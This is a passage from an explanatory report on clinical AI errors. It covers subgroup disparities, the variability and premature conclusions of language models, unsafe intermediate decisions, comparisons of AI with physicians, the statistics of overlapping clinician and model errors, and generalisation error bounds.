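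Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used a clustering program, which sorts images by similarity, to search for unrecorded groups. The model they had trained to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays was 87% accurate on 22,281 test images. Its sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded characteristics, such as age, ethnicity or the angle of the X-ray, and from 10% to 98% across the 15 groups the program found in the same images. The group with the lowest sensitivity was largely men with a high body mass index.

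Part of this wider range comes from the method. The program sorted images partly by the model's predictions, so it could group images that the model had flagged. Searching this way tends to find larger gaps than searching without the predictions. In the group with 98% sensitivity, the model had called nearly every heart enlarged, and its specificity was only 2%. That group still shows where the model raises false alarms.

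Rafferty and Rajan found large gaps in performance even between ordinary age groups. Their best model for CheXpert had an AUC of 0.883 for patients aged 40 to 64 but 0.597 for patients under 40, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. They attribute the gap to the small number of younger patients in the training data. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in a Spanish collection where 63% of the patients were over 65, the model still did worse on them than on patients aged 40 to 64.

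### Equal test scores, different answers

A good test score may not show how a model will perform on a particular patient. Researchers call a training task underspecified when many different models fit the data equally well. For example, one model might detect a collapsed lung by the lung's edge and another by the chest drain used to treat it. Both could get the same score if nearly every test patient with a collapsed lung had a drain.

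Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured how much individual predictions can vary. They trained 50 copies of a model for each combination of five kinds of medical image and four network designs, 1,000 models in all. Within each combination, the copies differed only in the random starting values of the network's last layer. The accuracy of 998 models was not significantly different from that of the best copy in the same combination. Yet the copies gave conflicting answers for 1.2% of the images in the most stable combination, which classified blood cells, and for 50% in the least stable, which classified breast ultrasound scans.

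Those percentages include every image on which at least one of the 50 copies disagreed, so two randomly chosen copies would disagree less often. The tests for equal accuracy were also weak where there were few images. Copies of one breast ultrasound model differed in accuracy by up to 16 percentage points, and a larger test might have shown that some really were worse. Neither limitation changes the main finding that, for some patients, the answer depended on a random number.

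This variation resembles the noise between radiologists, but it is harder to notice. Two radiologists who read the same mammogram can see that they disagree, whereas a hospital normally installs one copy of a model and never learns what other copies would have predicted. Comparing copies would not reveal every error, because all 50 were wrong about some of the same images. Better models varied less; a larger network raised accuracy on eye scans from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of scans on which all copies agreed rose by about ten percentage points.

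### Errors of language models

A large language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to give helpful answers. It can write both diagnoses and treatment plans, so it can go wrong in more ways than a program that only answers yes or no. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 types of medical error, including invented studies, wrong doses, missed drug interactions, omitted safeguards and failure to ask for information.

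Fabricated content is hard to spot because it reads like the rest of the answer. Farrow and colleagues inserted single errors into otherwise unchanged answers and scored both versions with the checklists that developers use to test medical models. The scores often stayed the same. In one example, the checklist did not distinguish a safe instruction from one with a hundredfold dose error. Because the researchers planted the errors, the study doesn't show how often models make them, but it suggests that published scores miss some serious ones.

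Newer models are better at quoting real sources. On a measure of verbatim quotation in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini scored between 35% and 39% over three rounds, and the later GPT-5 mini scored at least 97%. But even a genuine quotation may not support the claim attached to it.

High averages can hide isolated failures here too. Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, tested 11 language models on 690 difficult scenarios. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored zero on at least one of them. (The researchers work for John Snow Labs, a company that sells healthcare AI.)

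#### Order and repetition

The order of the facts in a case should not affect a model's performance. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Hager and colleagues, which found that changing the order shifted the performance of clinical language models by 5% to 18%.

Newer models still have this problem. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, gave nine models the facts of 1,050 published cases one at a time. After each fact, the model could wait or choose one of ten diagnoses. The researchers shuffled only the facts that came before there was enough evidence for a diagnosis, so a model that waited for enough evidence should have been unaffected. Shuffling changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of comparisons, depending on the model. These changes include cases in which the model answered in one order but never answered in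 the other.

Many of the models answered too early, like the doctors who stop looking once a diagnosis seems to fit. Seven had a reasoning mode, in which the model works through intermediate steps before answering. With this mode on, they answered too early even more often, in 94% to almost 100% of cases. The exact rates are uncertain because other AI models judged when the evidence was sufficient, but the result held when the researchers allowed a margin of one or two facts. All nine models had downloadable weights, and the best closed models may do better.

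A model can also give different answers to the same question. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a small model ran each task five times on identical patient records. The set of orders varied in all 43 groups of runs in which the model placed medical orders. In 28 groups, the runs differed in a recorded code or value, a dose, or the substance to be measured. The benchmark scores often didn't reflect this variation, because different orders were all marked as failures. A larger model or a lower temperature might vary less.

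#### False premises

Patients often ask questions that rest on a mistaken assumption. Someone who asks how many days before a dental filling to stop taking a blood thinner assumes that stopping is necessary, and a dentist might reply that it isn't. A model that answers the question as asked would give a number of days. *MedRedFlag* (2026) collects real patient questions to which a doctor replied by correcting such an assumption.

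False information in the case itself has a similar effect. When Feng and colleagues inserted a misleading finding, a strongly misleading version reduced accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points more than a weakly misleading one. Telling a model to challenge every premise is not a simple fix, because *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that unreliable premise-checking worsens answers to general questions.

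#### Missing information

Doctors regularly have to decide before all the results are in. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) used 16 clinical scores to test whether language models can tell when a missing result could change the decision. One score, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives two points for a previous stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over. Two points or more means high risk.

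A patient who has had a stroke is therefore at high risk whatever the other answers are. A 60-year-old with high blood pressure, no heart failure and no previous stroke has one point. If nobody knows whether this patient has diabetes, the right answer is "unable to determine". In general, if S_min and S_max are the lowest and highest totals the known facts allow and T is the threshold, the answer is settled when S_min ≥ T or S_max < T, and open otherwise.

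Watanabe and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 94 cases. They tested each model only on scores it had explained correctly. With complete information and an instruction to reason step by step, the models were right in 96% to 100% of cases. When missing facts left the answer open, they were right in 36% to 73%. A physician classified 125 wrong answers. In 102 (81.6%), the model had assumed a value for the missing item and then reached a firm conclusion. In another 18, the model treated the fact that an item was missing as decisive, for example by declining to answer when the known facts were enough.

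Telling the models to admit uncertainty helped on some cases and hurt on others. Llama 4 Maverick's score rose from 73% to 86% on the open cases but fell from 81% to 62% on incomplete cases that had a definite answer. The instruction seems to have made it decline more often without much improving its choice of when to decline. The researchers did not test any doctors, reasoning that a person could in theory answer every case correctly. Doctors also jump to conclusions, so the benchmark shows a weakness in the models but not how much worse they are than clinicians. Models released since then may do better.

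### Unsafe steps on the way to a correct diagnosis

Most evaluations score only the final answer, but a patient can be harmed before anyone reaches it. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) examined the earlier steps by replaying 300 cases in stages. At each stage, an AI system received only the information available by then and had to propose tests and treatments and say whether to send the patient home. It gave a final diagnosis at the last stage. None of its decisions affected a real patient.

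An AI judge rated every decision for potential harm and clinical soundness. AI judges are unreliable at rating harm, so groups of three annotators with clinical backgrounds also rated every decision in 300 of the 1,289 replays, and senior physicians settled large disagreements. The researchers used these human ratings to estimate the rates for all the replays. Among replays with an acceptable final diagnosis, the table gives the share that included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential harm, or at least one clinically unacceptable decision.

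| Source of cases | Cases | AI systems | Potentially harmful decision | Unacceptable decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients, Chinese teaching hospital | 96 | 7 | 55.2% | 24.8% |
| Heart patients, US hospital (MIMIC-IV) | 96 | 4 | 76.2% | 51.0% |
| Written cases from several specialties (ASCENT) | 108 | 4 | 39.6% | 24.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading commercial model tested only on the Chinese set, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its replays. Of these, 35.2% included a potentially harmful decision. Across the Chinese set, the most common failure was omitting an urgent action, such as starting a drug that prevents clots. Most severe errors in NOHARM, a benchmark of single consultations, are also omissions.

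The rates are high partly because a hospital stay involves several decisions. Physicians' ratings implied that about a quarter of individual decisions in the Chinese set were potentially harmful. If each stay involved four decisions, each with an independent 25% chance of being potentially harmful, 68% of stays would include at least one such decision.

The ratings are uncertain. In a pilot study, ten annotators judged the same 50 errors, and their agreement on which were potentially harmful was barely better than chance (kappa 0.16). The confidence interval for the 55.2% is 42.9% to 66.9%. The audit did not assess the decisions of the patients' own doctors in the same way, so it cannot show whether the AI systems were more dangerous than ordinary care. It does show that a correct final diagnosis is poor evidence that the earlier advice was safe.

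### How these errors differ from clinicians' errors

Learned models omit actions and reach hasty conclusions, as clinicians did in the Swiss hospital study, but the causes differ. Software does not get tired or lose its place when a phone rings. An image model with fixed settings gives the same answer to the same scan at the end of a night shift as at the start. A language model may answer differently on a second run, but not because of fatigue.

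Every hospital that installs the same version of a model gets the same blind spots, so a patient who goes to another of these hospitals for a second opinion gains nothing from the software there. A radiologist with a blind spot for one kind of tumour, by contrast, puts only that radiologist's own patients at risk, and a colleague may catch the mistake. But a developer who finds a fault in a model may be able to correct it everywhere with one update, whereas retraining thousands of doctors would take years.

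People also find it hard to predict where a model will fail. Someone who can explain the CHADS₂ score can normally see when a missing answer matters, so a correct explanation from a student is good evidence of competence. The models in ClinDet-Bench gave correct explanations and still failed. Image models can use patterns that people do not notice, which may lead to errors that some philosophers call strange. A doctor who double-checks only the cases that look difficult may therefore check the wrong ones. Even specialists who study a model's failures cannot always explain them. Bissoto and colleagues found two groups of X-rays, both marked by tubes and other medical devices. The same model's sensitivity was 39% on one group and 15% on the other, and nothing in the patients' records explained the difference.

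## Error rates compared, and whether both fail on the same patients

Doctors and learned models make errors for different reasons, but we can't infer from this which makes more errors or whether they fail on the same patients. Many studies compare error rates, but few check for shared errors. A hospital that wants a model to catch its doctors' mistakes needs to know both the error rates and how much the errors overlap.

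### Diagnosis from written records

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared OpenAI's o1 models, which date from late 2024, with hundreds of physicians in six experiments. The most realistic one used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of a Boston teaching hospital. The o1 model and two experienced physicians each listed likely diagnoses at three stages: at triage, when staff judged how urgent the case was; after an emergency physician had seen the patient; and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other physicians scored the lists without being told who or what had written them, and could rarely guess. The table gives the share of patients for whom the list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

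| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 missed the diagnosis in 25 patients and the two physicians missed it in 34 and 38. By admission, these misses had fallen to 14, 16 and 23. The model's lead over the better physician shrank from nine patients to two as more information came in, and Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only at the first two stages. Two physicians are a small sample, and at admission they differed from each other by seven patients, more than the gap between the better one and o1. The scoring was also uncertain, because the two scorers gave the same mark to only 54% of the lists.

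The physicians in this experiment, like the model, worked only from text. A doctor at the bedside can also see how ill a patient looks and hear hesitation in an answer, so the physicians' error rates here may be higher than those of the doctors who treated these patients. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior researchers, told Narang in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* that language models are very good at combining information that a physician has already gathered and selected, but poor at much of the gathering. Emergency doctors also spend much of their effort on deciding whom to treat first and where to send each patient, which the experiment did not test.

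The other five experiments used written cases and also mostly favoured the model. On five cases about treatment and other next steps, an early version of the model, o1-preview, had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using their usual resources and 41% for physicians using the older GPT-4. On six diagnostic cases the medians were 97% for the model and 74% for physicians, but with so few cases the difference could have been due to chance. The model's advantage was least clear for diagnoses that are dangerous to miss. It listed a median of 92% of these at triage, which was not significantly more than physicians did.

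### Newer systems

More recent systems have larger reported leads over physicians. In October 2026 Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, a program in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes it as more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives accuracies of about 83% for MAI-DxO and about 36% for physicians who could look things up, on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

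One of the five imaginary doctors looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, which directly counters anchoring. One patient had weak legs, repeated falls, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 working alone ordered a series of tests for nerve disorders. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with the patient's earlier stomach surgery and a diet with little fruit, tested for vitamin C and diagnosed scurvy.

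The cases were unusually hard, as in Frey and colleagues' study of hormone disorders, so the physicians' 64% error rate does not conflict with the 15% that Marx and colleagues found among Swiss inpatients. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, cautions that most comparisons of physicians and AI use simulated cases and orderly case descriptions, and do not show that a system is safe or effective in real care.

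AI's lead over doctors might disappear on long, disorderly records. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) reports Rodman's view that o1 would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. Newer models still struggle with such records. On Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, a benchmark of reasoning over long and fragmented medical records, the two best pass rates are 43.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41.7% for GPT-6 Astra. The tasks come from reviewing insurance and healthcare claims, and without physicians' scores on the same records, we can't tell whether doctors would do better.

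### Potentially harmful advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025; fully revised July 2026) introduced a benchmark that measures how often medical advice could harm a patient. This covers the advice that follows a diagnosis, which diagnostic accuracy leaves out. The benchmark uses 100 real questions that Stanford doctors had sent to specialists, with details altered to protect patients' privacy, plus ten variants of each that differ only in irrelevant details. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular scan or starting a particular drug, from one to nine. Leaving out an action rated seven or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated three or lower is an error of commission. An error is severe only if all three physicians who rated the action independently gave it the most extreme rating.

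In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug but wanted to continue it. GPT-5.5 recommended withholding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving the next dose more slowly, with drugs to dampen the reaction.

Wu and colleagues' main analysis covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. The systems' advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was safer than no advice.

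The clinical tools did better as a group than the best general models. AMBOSS identifies its own product, LiSA, as the system with the 2.9% rate in *Independent benchmark* (2026). Phull (2026), the chief medical officer of a competing company, writes in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* that the company's tool also outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Both companies are advertising their own products, but Wu and colleagues ran the tests.

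These percentages come from scoring written advice against a checklist, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of harm in real care. Their automatic grader was strict and often counted an action as omitted if the answer implied it but didn't state it. Many omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might also leave out of a short reply. On the other hand, requiring three unanimous ratings makes it harder for an error to count as severe. The grader seems sound, since it agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another (kappa 0.80 and 0.78).

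### Physicians with AI, without it, and AI alone

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 American physicians, all generalists. Each wrote plans for six of the cases: two without AI, two with a chat window to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource the physician liked, including AI. The researchers scored the plans with a version of the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

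Precision, which corresponds to positive predictive value, is the share of recommended actions that were appropriate. Recall, which corresponds to sensitivity, is the share of appropriate actions that the plan included. This version of the measures gives more weight to actions where an error could do more harm.

Physicians scored modestly higher when they had access to AI, under both arrangements, but their plans still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. The comparison with AI alone is weaker than the others because AI alone was not one of the randomised groups. The researchers ran the models separately on the same 100 cases, with nearly the same instructions as the physicians. The cases were puzzling outpatient problems, mostly of low urgency, so the ranking might differ on a hospital ward.

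Many physicians made little use of GPT-5.4's help. Those who used the chat window sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and they often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4. Wu and colleagues conclude that the physicians and the AI made complementary errors. This must be partly true, because the combined plans could only have beaten GPT-5.4 if physicians had thought of some appropriate actions that it had missed. But much of the gain may come from the scoring method, because most severe errors in the benchmark were omissions, and merging two lists can never add an omission.

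### Why overlap matters as much as the rate

Suppose a doctor and a model each misdiagnose 10% of patients. With these same error rates, the model could catch all of the doctor's mistakes if they fail on different patients, but none if they fail on the same ones.

Error rates alone are not enough to tell whether a model and a physician fail on the same patients. In the Boston emergency study, o1 missed the diagnosis at triage in 25 of the 76 patients, and the better physician missed it in 34. Those totals would be the same whether the two missed entirely different patients or all 25 of o1's misses were among the physician's 34. In the first case, at least one of them would have been right about every patient. In the second, o1 would have been right about only nine of the patients the physician got wrong.

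The share of patients whom both get wrong is called the joint error or double-fault rate. If e₁ is the clinician's error rate and e₂ the model's,

joint error = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

ρ (rho) is the correlation between the clinician's errors and the model's. The formula comes from scoring each patient 1 if the clinician is wrong and 0 if the clinician is right, then doing the same for the model. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both are wrong, so its average over all patients is the joint error. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is ρ times the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of a list of zeros and ones with average e is √(e(1 − e)).

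When the errors are statistically independent, ρ is zero and the joint error is e₁ times e₂. For example, if a doctor and a model each misdiagnose 10% of patients, both would be wrong about the same 1% of patients. They share more errors than this when ρ is positive and fewer when it is negative.

### The paired-error audit

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure the overlap on their own cases before they start using a language model. A clinician first records a diagnosis and a plan without seeing the model's answer. A fixed version of the model then receives the same information, and evaluators compare both answers with a reference standard chosen in advance. They illustrate the method with an invented audit of 1,000 cases:

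| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The clinician's error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. Independent errors would coincide in 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases, or about seven patients. The actual joint error is 1.5%, which is 2.1 times as high. Putting these numbers into the formula gives

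ρ = (0.0150 − 0.0071) / √(0.095 × 0.905 × 0.075 × 0.925) ≈ 0.10.

In this example, a correlation of only 0.10 between the model's errors and the clinician's doubles the number of patients whom neither diagnoses correctly. When errors are rare, few would be shared if they were independent, so even a weak correlation increases that number by a large proportion. In the table, the model misdiagnoses about 6.6% of the patients whom the clinician gets right (60 of 905) and about 15.8% of those whom the clinician gets wrong (15 of 95). The model is therefore about 84.2% accurate on the clinician's mistakes, and a hospital that expected 92.5%, its overall accuracy, would overestimate how many of those mistakes it could correct.

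The model would have the right answer for 80 of the clinician's 95 mistakes. Whether patients benefit overall depends on whether the clinician accepts those corrections and rejects the 60 errors that only the model makes. Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians who can see the model's answers. They also suggest a stricter limit on shared errors in serious cases, since a shared mistake about a heart attack does far more harm than one about a cold.

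Small audits cannot establish whether a model's errors are independent of a doctor's. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if it and the doctor are both wrong more than 1.2 times as often as independence predicts, and treating an audit as inconclusive if the confidence interval includes that threshold. With the error rates in the example, a pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, because seven expected shared errors are too few to rule out a 20% excess. Even with 20,000 cases, the pair would pass only 60% of audits. Few hospitals could establish the correct diagnosis for 20,000 patients, let alone do it again after each software update. A less demanding threshold would be more practical, but it would let through models that share more of the doctors' mistakes.

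Amoei and colleagues know of no such published table for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases. The evidence on overlap in errors comes from other settings, and much of it is indirect.

### Why independence cannot be assumed

The fact that a brain and a computer program work very differently does not guarantee that they fail independently. Software engineers once hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write several versions of the same program, expecting that the versions would rarely fail together. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this by running 27 independently developed versions on a million test inputs each. As Amoei and colleagues recount, the versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

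Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained in 1985 why this should happen. Some inputs are harder than others, and even programs with different designs tend to fail on the hard ones. The same reasoning applies to patients. Suppose that 90% of patients are easy to diagnose, and that a doctor and a model each get 5% of them wrong. The other 10% are hard, and each gets 55% of those wrong. Within each group, the errors are independent. Both the doctor and the model have an overall error rate of 10%, so independence across all patients would give a joint error of 1%. The actual figure is

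0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%.

The doctor and the model have not influenced each other, and they may go wrong in entirely different ways. They share more errors than independence predicts only because the same patients are hard for both. If the patients who were hard for the doctor were easy for the model, and the reverse, they would share fewer errors than independence predicts. Whether the same patients are hard for both therefore has to be measured.

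Doctors and models probably find some of the same cases difficult, such as tumours that leave no trace on a mammogram. Language models also learn largely from text written by people, and may pick up the habits of thought that mislead doctors. Researchers have observed anchoring, for example, in both. However, a doctor might anchor on a patient's first complaint while a model anchors on the order of facts in its instructions, and they would then make errors on different patients.

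### Overlap in reading mammograms

Most of the direct evidence comes from breast screening, because hospitals keep the images and eventually learn who had cancer. The Swedish screening trial cannot be used to compare the errors of AI and radiologists, because its radiologists worked with the AI rather than separately.

Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, studied 729 Australian women with breast cancer whose previous mammograms two radiologists had reported as normal. Experts re-examined the earlier images and judged that 24.8% of the cancers had been visible but missed. Two AI models detected 83% and 80% of these missed cancers, compared with 90% and 87% of the cancers that the researchers classed as truly detected at screening. Both models therefore failed about 1.6 times as often on the cancers that two radiologists had missed. They also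 did worse on tumours whose position the experts could not agree on.

These results suggest that radiologists and AI have trouble detecting some of the same cancers, but the overlap is far from complete, since the models found about four in five of the cancers that radiologists missed. If the models read the later mammograms, that figure overstates how many misses AI could have prevented, because the tumours would have had time to grow. The study also included only women with cancer, so it can't be used to assess shared false alarms.

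Other research suggests that AI and radiologists have different weaknesses. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) searched 1,829 examinations from earlier studies for cancers on which radiologists and a commercial AI system had disagreed. They ended up with 26, of which the AI had missed 15 and the radiologists 11. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the radiologists missed. Fourteen other radiologists looked at the images and more often described the cancers missed by the original radiologists as very visible and very likely malignant, but neither difference was statistically significant.

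If the pattern is real, combining the two would help, because a system that rarely overlooks large tumours could catch one that a radiologist missed. But 26 cases are very few. The researchers counted a cancer as missed by people if at least one radiologist had failed to flag it, even if others had seen it. They also selected only cases where the system and a radiologist disagreed, which excludes every cancer that both missed, so nobody can calculate from their data how often both miss the same cancer.

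An earlier review, *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024), gives reason for caution about the size difference. It found seven studies covering 447,676 screening examinations, but few of the studies described the cancers that AI had missed. In one Swedish study that did, the AI missed seven cancers. Three were no larger than 7 mm, but another three measured 20 mm.

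*Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* (Lewis, Wells and colleagues, 2026) is a small pilot study of tiny calcium deposits, which can be harmless or an early sign of cancer. An AI model and 35 readers assessed the same 30 cases, ten of them cancers. The AI was wrong on seven cases, and on each of six cases more than half of the readers were wrong. Only one case, a cancer, was in both groups. If the errors were independent, the average overlap would be 1.4 cases (7 × 6 / 30), so the result is compatible with independence. It is also compatible with a fair amount of overlap, since one more shared case would have put the count above that average.

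Lewis and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.37 between the AI's cancer scores and the human readers' results. This measures agreement between their assessments, whereas the ρ in the joint-error formula measures correlation between their errors. Two good readers should give similar scores simply because both recognise obvious cancers. The researchers also chose the AI's cut-off for calling a case suspicious after seeing how different cut-offs performed on the same 30 cases. A different cut-off would have changed which cases counted as AI errors, and therefore the overlap with the human readers' errors. The effect can be large. In Zeng and colleagues' review, raising the cut-off of one commercial system from 3 to 9 on its ten-point scale reduced false positives from 72% to 11% of examinations, while false negatives rose from 0.02% to 0.12%.

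The Sydney researchers who ran the pilot also worked on the study by Jiang and colleagues, and both studies used versions of the same AI model. One study suggests that the model and clinicians have difficulty with the same patients, and the other does not. The kind of abnormality may explain the difference, but so may chance, because the pilot was small.

### Overlap between physicians and language models

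In the largest comparison of physicians' errors with those of language models, Nikolas Zöller and colleagues gave the same 2,133 written cases to physicians and several models in 2025. According to Amoei and colleagues, the errors of a physician and a model differed more than the errors of two models did. A hospital looking for a second opinion on a model's diagnosis would then have more to gain from a physician than from another model of similar accuracy. However, a physician and a model can still share more errors than they would if their errors were independent.

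Two models can also make partly different errors, especially if different companies developed them. Wu and colleagues had language models revise advice on the NOHARM cases. The final score averaged 2.6 percentage points higher when a model revised a different model's advice than when it revised its own. Most of the benefit depended on having a strong model do the final revision, and some combinations did no better than the best model alone.

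Errors that start out nearly independent may become correlated once the doctor and the model see each other's answers. Everett and colleagues examined this in 2026 with 58 cases from a randomised trial of doctors working with AI. Amoei and colleagues report that the model's list included all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the doctor, and in 3% when it answered first. Some of that repetition may be harmless, because a model can copy a doctor's list and add the right diagnosis to it. But a model that adopts a doctor's wrong diagnosis can no longer act as a check on it, and an audit in which the two answered separately would not have revealed the problem.

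## Bounding an average error rate by testing

The error rates compared so far all came from limited numbers of cases, such as the 76 emergency patients in Boston. Another 76 patients would have given somewhat different rates. An error bound allows for this by setting a ceiling on the true error rate, which is the average over the whole population the cases came from. The true rate stays under the ceiling with a stated confidence, usually 95%, if certain assumptions hold.

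Developers can calculate a bound using data from the patients they trained the model on or from new patients. The training data are already available but give much weaker bounds, because training selects a model that does well on those patients.

### Bounds from the training data

Suppose somebody chooses a single prediction rule without looking at any data and then tries it on n patients. The probability that its observed error rate falls more than ε below its true error rate is at most e^(−2nε²). Training is different, because it selects one rule from a huge number of candidates, and some candidates will do well on the training patients by luck. If there are |H| candidates, the probability that at least one of them looks better than it is by more than ε is at most |H|e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ, the risk of error that the developers will accept, and solving for ε gives the finite-class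 bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

A neural network with a million adjustable numbers, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22.2 million. With 100,000 training patients and 95% confidence, the square-root term is about 10.5, so the ceiling is the training error plus 1,050 percentage points. No error rate can exceed 100%, so the bound is true but useless, and researchers call such bounds vacuous. Reducing that term to five percentage points would take about 4.4 billion patients.

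The formula gives every possible setting equal weight, although training is far more likely to reach some than others. Wilson (2025) presents a version with unequal weights in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. Researchers give each rule h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, and ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H|. Equal weights give the formula above. If the weights favour rules with short descriptions, the bound is low for a model that fits the training data well and compresses into a small file. If the network above could be compressed to 1,000 bytes, the added term would be about 17 percentage points.

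Wilson uses this result to explain why networks can learn despite having more parameters than the classical trade-off seems to allow. A vast range of possible rules does no harm if training tends to find a simple one. The explanation is plausible, but a margin of 17 percentage points is too wide to reassure a clinic.

### What tighter bounds achieve

Researchers usually test new bounds on standard collections of pictures. One collection, CIFAR-10, contains 60,000 small photographs in ten categories, such as cats and trucks. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, applied two existing kinds of bound to an ordinary network that misclassified 5.8% of the test photographs. One gave a ceiling on the error rate of more than 10^21 percent, and the other gave 90.6%, which is about the error rate of random guessing.

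Their own method gave an upper bound of 17.4%. It uses a second model whose error rate has a tight upper bound, and measures how often the two models disagree on unlabelled photographs. The original network can be wrong only where the second model is wrong or the two disagree, so adding the upper bounds on those two rates gives an upper bound on the network's error rate.

In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) lowered the CIFAR-10 ceiling to 12.4%, for a network with a test error of 4.3%. They split the training photographs into five parts and trained a network on four of them. A very simple classifier then labelled each photograph in the fifth part from the training photographs that the network represented most similarly. The classifier was wrong on 5.7% of the photographs and disagreed with the network on 1.8%. The network disagreed on 1.2% with another network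 trained on all five parts. Adding these three rates and allowances for chance gives 12.4%. On a harder collection with 100 categories, their best ceiling was 44.6%, against a test error of 19.4%.

Both methods get their best results partly by holding back some data, as ordinary testing does. An ordinary test gives a tighter bound. If a network misclassifies 430 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test photographs, its true error rate is below 4.7% with 95% confidence. The more elaborate bounds are a poor substitute for a labelled test set when a hospital has one. They are useful for studying what a network has learned, and Bazinet and colleagues' method may help where labels are scarce.

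Bounds for language models are looser. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports an upper bound on how uncertain Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, is about the next piece of text. The bound is 13.6 bits, equivalent to guessing among about 12,000 equally likely pieces. It is "non-vacuous" because it is below the 18.0 bits for random guessing, but it is far above the model's measured uncertainty of 6.4 bits, which is equivalent to guessing among about 86 pieces. Neither the bound nor the measured figure limits how often the model gives a wrong diagnosis.

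### Bounds from fresh cases

If nobody used the test patients to build or choose the model, the test evaluates only one rule, so |H| is 1. With 100,000 such patients, the added term in the finite-class bound drops from 1,050 percentage points to 0.4.

An exact calculation gives a tighter result. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, compares each fresh case to the toss of a biased coin that comes up "error" with probability p, the true error rate. The probability of seeing k or fewer errors in n cases is

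P(k or fewer errors) = Σ (n choose j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j), summed over j = 0, 1, …, k.

The upper limit is the largest value of p for which this probability is still at least 5%. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing so few errors would be less than 5%. Five errors in 500 patients give an observed rate of 1% and an upper limit of 2.1%. The same calculation in the other direction gives a lower limit, and the two limits form the Clopper–Pearson interval, published in 1934.

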